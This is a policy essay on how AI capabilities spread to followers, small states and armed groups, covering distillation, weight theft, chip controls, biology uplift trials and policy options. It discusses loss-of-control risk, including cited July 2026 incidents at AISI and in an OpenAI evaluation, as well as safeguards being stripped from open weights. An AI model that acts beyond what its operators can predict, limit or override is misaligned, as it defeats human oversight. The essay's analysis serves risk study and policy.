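**Training on a rival's outputs.** In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs one or more accounts, but not the stronger model's weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. How much distillation shortens the lag is unknown. A developer can't distill a model it can't access, which gives companies another reason to hold a model back. But Z.ai got GLM-5.3 to a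 similar level within five months of an announcement that gave it no outputs to train on, or within three months if counted from when Fable 5 went on sale.

**Theft of weights.** A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would cut the lag to zero. In 2023, Meta lost control of its LLaMA model when somebody posted the weights online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. But a thief would have only the model, not the laboratory that made it, so the lag would start growing again. If the length of tasks that leading models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, then a year from now a model stolen today would handle tasks a tenth as long as the leader's.

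Training a capable model takes less computation than it once did. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, some 21 months after GPT-4, scored 133 to GPT-4's 126 in Epoch AI's data and took less than a sixth as much computation to train. Running models has also become cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A thousand attempts at $46 each would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of a TB2 drone.

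Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also reports that Chinese open models are about four months behind and drastically cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### Chips and fissile material

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after Hiroshima. Bomb designs are hard to keep secret, and a small laboratory can do the final assembly, so governments that want to stop the spread concentrate on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe producing this material as both a constraint and a warning sign. Production is difficult, and it requires large plants that inspectors and satellites can often find.

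Advanced chips resemble fissile material in some ways. Only a few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them in data centres that are very hard to hide. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of these controls and a crackdown on distillation.

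A nine-month lag would be two and a half doublings, so the follower's AI could handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the leader's. That is still a delay of months, whereas controls on fissile material have helped hold the number of nuclear states to nine for decades. One reason for the difference is that physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, while better methods keep reducing how much computation a given level of AI needs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, with about one-eleventh of the computation. Epoch AI rates its own estimate of GPT-5's computation as speculative, but a modest error would not eliminate so large a difference.

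The bigger difference is that every new bomb needs more fissile material, while a model needs a large number of chips only once, for training. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights can run it on far fewer chips. A state that controls chips can therefore limit who trains frontier models and how many copies a rival can run at once, but it has much less control over who runs a single copy.

Khlaaf and colleagues go further and argue that limits on computing power and on the release of weights address the wrong problem. They say that models already on sale can help with surveillance and targeting, partly because their training data contain so much personal information, and that an adversary can extract data from a model or imitate it through ordinary access. Maven's use in 2026 supports their warning about existing models. Their case against restricting weights is weaker, because if imitating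 a model through an account were as good as having its weights, the best open models would not still be months behind the best closed ones.

### Weights and exploits

A software patch can make an exploit worthless, but a developer can't patch a model that is already on someone else's computer. AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible", because users can remove its safeguards and share copies that nobody can monitor or recall.

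Weights keep working as well as ever, but they lose value as defenders get better models, which software makers can use to find and fix the flaws an old model would exploit. A copy of Mythos Preview would be much less dangerous to a bank in 2028 than it was in April 2026, if the bank had kept its systems up to date. For uses with no defender, the old model would be as dangerous as on the day of its release.

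A stolen exploit also has one narrow use, while a model can write new exploits, translate captured documents and answer a novice's questions. Small states failed to use leaked cyber tools well partly because they had too few skilled people. A strong model supplies some of that skill, which is the main reason to doubt that the long delays between acquiring earlier weapons and using them well will carry over to AI.

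### Electricity and the work of integration

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) think AI should be compared with electricity and the computer, not with weapons. They class all three as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies to yield their benefits. Such technologies affect military power slowly, through many applications and through the productivity of the whole economy.

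Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. An owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. The large gains came only after plants changed their whole layout so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces were also slow. The dynamo dates from 1871, but military uses such as radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and fire control took many decades to spread across the services.

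Ding and Dafoe also argue that the gains from general-purpose technologies go mainly to armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it could not take full advantage of electricity because its electrical industry was weak. Russia's output of electricity per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap between strong and weak states to persist, whereas other scholars, including Horowitz, had suggested that general-purpose technologies would narrow it because private companies develop them and they therefore spread quickly.

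Maven fits their account fairly well, because adding the model was easier than building the system around it. When the Pentagon added Claude, about seven years into the project, the system already had satellites, drones, communications and a command staff. A small state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets none of those.

In one respect, though, electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Each country had to build its own power stations and cables before it could use electricity. AI can use networks and computers that most armies already have, and a model can help write the software that connects it to other systems. Ding and Dafoe wrote before models could do that. Breaking into computers or producing propaganda takes hardly any integration with other systems, but finding and hitting moving ships takes nearly as much as before.

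### Who can cut off the supply

American export limits on armed drones lost most of their effect once China began selling them. This shift has gone further in open-weight AI, since the best supplier is already Chinese. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

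If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights and everyone else carried on, the best open model would be Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, the follower lag would rise from 93 days to 177. The best open model could then complete tasks about a third as long as the leader can, compared with a little over half as long now. One government's decision could therefore roughly double the lag, but only for future models, since the existing weights would stay on thousands of computers.

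China has begun to write rules that could be used in this way, though the current draft would not restrict most open releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

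On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

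A ban binding federal contractors would not affect what a militia or a foreign ministry can download. Better American open models would give companies a reason to switch but would also add another independent supplier.

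## Which actors matter for which AI risk

A militia can download a strong AI model whatever Washington tells its own contractors. That matters only if the militia can do serious damage with it. A common argument holds that it can, and rests on the spread of earlier weapons:

1. Small states and armed groups obtained earlier advanced weapons.
2. AI spreads at least as fast as those weapons did.
3. An actor that possesses a dangerous model can do serious harm with it.
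4. Small states and armed groups therefore matter for AI risk.

### Whether the premises hold

Small actors obtained some earlier weapons. Breech-loading rifles reached every state, Azerbaijan bought drones that helped it win a war, and the Houthis fired a type of missile that few states own. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and three-quarters of states still had no armed drones in 2025. Examples like the Houthis are also selective, since al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch fights in the same country and has no comparable missiles.

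Finished AI models spread at least as fast as advanced weapons did. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by months, while in most cases small states owned a weapon only years or decades after the great powers. The ability to train a frontier model spreads more slowly than weapons did, as do targeting systems such as Maven.

The weakest premise is that possessing a technology is enough to make an actor dangerous. Armenia owned accurate missiles and lost its war, Iraq could not keep its Chinese drones fit to fly, and a copy of Stuxnet is of little use against a different plant. But North Korea turned a leaked American exploit into a worldwide attack in 28 days, and the Houthis drove much of the world's shipping away from the Suez Canal. In both cases the attacker had many poorly defended targets and did not much care which of them it hit.

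The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly. Businesses have to build products and reorganise work before they gain much from AI, they write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), but an attacker can skip that process. This is true of a hacker with a laptop, but armed groups can be as slow as businesses. Al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, for example, took seven years to copy Islamic State's drone bombs.

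The conclusion therefore holds for some harms and fails for others, so it has to be checked risk by risk.

### Being first, reaching a level, or equipping an army

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes two kinds of policy target in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. "Frontier targets" are whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. "Fixed-capability targets" are specific levels of capability, such as the level of skill at which a model could help a novice hack the American power grid. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few very expensive projects, but a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, so the number of actors to watch keeps growing.

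The history of weapons suggests adding integration. Some capabilities do little until an army has connected them to its sensors, weapons and staff.

| Risk | What the danger mainly depends on | Who matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over the most capable systems | Being first | A few leading companies and the governments that oversee them |
| Deliberate mass harm | Reaching a fixed level | Anyone with the intent, and whoever supplies the model |
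| War between great powers | Integration, and fear that a rival will be first | The United States, China and Russia, then their allies and proxies |
| Harm in smaller wars | Integration, often of fairly simple AI | The armies and groups fighting, and their suppliers |

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts with substantial autonomy and pursues aims its operators cannot reliably predict, limit or override. The case for concentrating on a few companies comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets at time *t* from spending *i* on computing as

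*p* = *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*), with *f*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*i*) > *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*)

The same money buys more AI performance each year, so small developers can reach levels that only large ones could once afford. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But large developers benefit from the same improvement, so they stay ahead and keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time.

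The model assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains and that performance has no ceiling. If there is a ceiling, leaders near it gain little from spending more, and followers catch up. Frontier AI shows no sign of a ceiling yet, and very few actors can compete. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries combined.

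Kempkey and colleagues cite two loss-of-control incidents from July 2026 that also involved organisations building or testing the leading models. One was at AISI. The other happened during a model evaluation and involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Followers still matter, because if systems become hard to control above some fixed level of capability, open-weight developers will reach that level too, perhaps with fewer precautions. But by then, defenders should have stronger systems and some experience of the problem. The first company to reach that level will have neither advantage, so its conduct matters most.

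### Deliberate mass harm

An attacker who wants to spread a disease or shut down hospitals needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world. Whether today's models are good enough is disputed, and the best evidence is about biology.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models had already raised this risk by 2024. They dispute the assumption, common in safety assessments, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three models released in 2024 and found that all three gave accurate guidance for recreating a live virus. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, has open weights, so nobody can withdraw it.

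Tests of a model's explanations don't show whether a beginner could follow them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus, using harmless substitutes. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other half had only the internet.

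Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with AI got further through the steps of most tasks, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), though this could also be chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

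The trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Experts had forecast that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it, but so few people finished that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. However, an attacker might have more time and motivation than a paid student.

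The trial's most important limit is that it covers models from mid-2025, and METR's time horizons have grown many times over since then. That growth is in software tasks and may not carry over to handling cells and pipettes, but it still makes the 2025 result a poor basis for judging a 2026 model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biological tasks done entirely at a computer. The contrast between the two studies fits the pattern in cyber tools, where copying code was easy but damaging a physical plant was hard.

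Attackers have also been slow to benefit from AI. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2025 review by David Wells that found terrorists' use of generative AI "largely ad hoc and experimental". In every public case, they could have got what it gave them in another way. Plots involving AI increased during 2025, and successful plots may leave less evidence than foiled ones, but the record so far does not suggest that access to AI quickly leads to mass killing.

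Nuclear weapons are a different case, because here AI is more likely to help a small state than a small group. Terrorists would need fissile material that only states produce, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts no act of nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years. A state with its own nuclear industry might use AI to design parts or hide a programme. Allison and Herzog describe the contest with a simple index:

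RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

*P* is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme, *D* is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to find it, and the index is *P* minus *D*. With *P* set at 20 and *D* at 50 today, the index starts at −30, meaning detection has the advantage. These scores are assumptions, not measurements. The more useful point is that commercial demand improves AI continuously, while inspectors have usually got better tools after a crisis, as they did when Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991.

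### The defender's window

If followers will eventually reach a dangerous level anyway, the time before they do is worth a great deal. Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous capability at time *T*, and followers reach it *L* months later. Defenders have to be ready by *T* + *L*. If they learn of the capability *N* months after *T* and then need *D* months to prepare, they are exposed for

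*N* + *D* − *L* months

or not at all if the result is zero or less. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | *L* | *N* | *D* | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| The company stays silent for two more months | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Followers speed up | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Defenders prepare faster | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A forecast warns them three months before *T* | 6 | −3 | 8 | 0 |

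In this example, a good forecast helps as much as if every follower took three months longer, and it does not require controlling them.

Preparation has to include deploying the defence. WannaCry hit hospitals that had not installed a patch that was already available. Defenders also don't always know how much time they have. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would shorten *L* without any new release.

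Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt to use such a window. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. It also reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Restricting a model creates a window only if rival companies lack comparable models or restrict theirs too.

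By June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were telling organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as a sign that governments no longer expect to keep the capability away from malicious actors. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* objects that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 did not come true, and predicts that the best open models will fall further behind. This prediction looked plausible in July, because AISI and CAISI (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models at cyber tasks. But in November Kimi K3's successor performed about as well as a closed model from June. Open models' lag in cyber security has stayed at around half a year or less.

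A short window helps defenders more in some fields than in others. Software makers can use a strong model to find flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models, and a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software patch. Toner therefore favours measures that do not depend on AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. She concedes that even a determined effort may fail if AI advances very fast.

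### Whether small wars feed the largest risks

Most research on AI and war concentrates on the great powers. In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues challenged this focus by examining "non-great-power conflicts", meaning all wars except those between great powers. These include civil wars, proxy wars and wars in which a great power fights a weaker state. They test the view that these conflicts matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe against the alternative that the two are within a factor of ten. They divide the alternative into three hypotheses: these conflicts make great-power war more likely, increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism, and increase the harm from loss of control over AI.

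**Great-power war.** They model direct escalation as a chain:

*P* = *R*<sub>small war</sub> × *R*<sub>involvement</sub> × *R*<sub>escalation</sub> × (1 − *R*<sub>de-escalation</sub>)

A small war breaks out, great powers join opposite sides, the pressure rises, and nobody manages to calm it. Indirect escalation has a separate formula:

*P* = *E*<sub>instability</sub> × *R*<sub>crisis</sub> × *R*<sub>crisis to war</sub>

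Here, small wars damage trust and speed up arms races, which multiplies an existing risk by the instability effect. An instability effect of 1 means that small wars don't change that risk.

Dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts produced no direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that luck and good management contained a high risk. Between 1977 and 1984, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. The argument is reasonable, because a few dozen conflicts without escalation are weak evidence that the risk was low. If there had been 50 such conflicts, a record of no escalation would still be compatible with a true risk of up to about 6 per cent per conflict. Kempkey and colleagues also fear that AI will leave leaders less time to think and fill crises with convincing fakes.

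**Catastrophic terrorism.** Expected harm is the product of the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity. Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely each factor is to rise as AI improves, using the British intelligence services' scale of probability terms.

| Pathway | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
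| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

War zones matter in this account because people can learn things there that they can't download, such as how to get past an enemy's countermeasures. The cartel members who reportedly trained in Ukraine are one example. Ukraine is also reported to have sent about 20 drone operators to the Syrian rebels who took power in 2024, though their help seems to have been modest. So far, human skill has spread this way, but Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed advanced AI capabilities spreading by the same routes.

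**Loss of control.** They treat this hypothesis as the most speculative and give it no formula. A government losing a war might rush an unreliable system into use, rely on it to replace officials who are gone, and be unable to notice or stop a failure. They also give the opposing argument that commanders under fire may prefer weapons they can predict.

The paper concludes that dismissing smaller actors is poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. It says these conclusions depend on smaller actors getting sufficiently capable AI, and it does not forecast when that will happen. Open-weight models partly meet that condition for hacking and planning, but much less so for the military systems in the escalation model.

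I find the paper's case for a connection persuasive, but its case for the size of that connection much less so. Its ratings measure confidence that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise, and it never estimates the risk of great-power war for comparison. On the indirect model alone, small wars would have to raise the chance of a great-power war by about 11 per cent to account for a tenth of that risk. The paper does not show whether the increase is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

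### The case that the leaders dominate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to compress decades of military research into a short time, so that whoever has it will "wield complete dominance over those who don’t". He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of a few decades produced a lopsided victory. If he is right, the follower lag matters much more between the United States and China than between either of them and a militia, and a lag of months could decide the outcome.

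The wars of 2026 are some evidence against complete dominance, since the United States had an enormous lead over Iran in targeting and still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. They don't refute the idea, because Aschenbrenner is writing about systems far beyond the ones Maven used.

The great powers would be the main actors in a great-power war whether or not his argument is true. They have the nuclear weapons and the largest forces. A proxy can start such a war by drawing in its patron, but it lacks the forces to fight one. The great powers' decisions about AI in early warning and command would directly affect a crisis, and fear of falling behind could be dangerous even if the feared advantage turned out to be small.

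Middle powers have some leverage. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them to secure access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, so that they keep enough economic and military power to bargain. With such access, they would be customers of the leaders more than independent sources of risk.

### Harm in smaller wars

Smaller wars already kill many people, and several involve AI. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

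Much of the AI in these wars is far from the frontier. Russia's Lancet loitering munition carries a small commercial Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the last part of the flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian official. Neither needs a model like Claude, so how quickly such tools reach other armies depends more on the supply of drones, chips and trained operators than on the follower lag in frontier AI.

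Suppliers are therefore actors too. Kempkey and colleagues cite estimates that China provides 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and report that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the factory at Alabuga. The Houthis likewise depend on Iran for their best missiles. A patron could make up for a client's lack of integration by providing satellite images, a target list or a few dozen technicians.

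Great powers also cause harm in smaller wars. The American war on Iran was a smaller war by Kempkey and colleagues' definition, and during it the world's most advanced targeting network failed to catch the error at Minab.

### Policies for each actor

**Leading companies.** Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require large developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also proposes monitoring how companies use AI internally, especially versions that follow any instruction. These rules suit loss-of-control risks because there are few companies to watch. Against misuse, they mainly help defenders start preparing earlier.

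**Chip suppliers.** Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters that train frontier models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise predicts that such controls will affect when a capability spreads and to whom, but not whether it spreads. Selling chips can also create a new competitor. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the United Arab Emirates was reportedly due to get hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Companies defend such sales by saying that China would otherwise supply the buyers. That was a good argument for selling armed drones after 2014, but Toner agreed with her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that China cannot make the chips.

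**Open-weight developers.** For deliberate mass harm, a developer's decision to release weights may matter more than anything a particular armed group does, because the release supplies every group at once and nobody can reverse it. Some developers take few precautions. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous cyber and biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer could test for specific dangers and delay release while defenders prepare. The delay helps only until another developer releases an equivalent model, so the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models would have to delay too.

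A permanent ban is harder to justify. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it would require governments to license models and control what researchers publish, and would still fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. They compare it to the failed American attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Toner reaches a similar conclusion but supports short, targeted delays. I think such delays are the better policy for capabilities that defenders can counter within months. They don't solve the problem of capabilities that defenders cannot counter at all, and Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict those before they appear.

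**Patrons and arms exporters.** The main tools here are the established ones of interception, sanctions and agreements not to supply certain groups. They work best when a client has one patron and the item is hard to replace, as with Iran's anti-ship missiles. Governments could apply them to targeting systems and military instructors, but not to a model that anyone can download. The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by participants in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries, explores whether they could cooperate to do so.

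Too many small states and armed groups could use advanced AI for governments to watch them all, so it makes more sense to protect what they might attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats this protection as a necessary complement to limits on the models. Schools, hospitals, power companies and small public agencies are among the least prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect this work because it needs money and cooperation from many institutions, whereas limiting the models takes only an order to a few AI companies.
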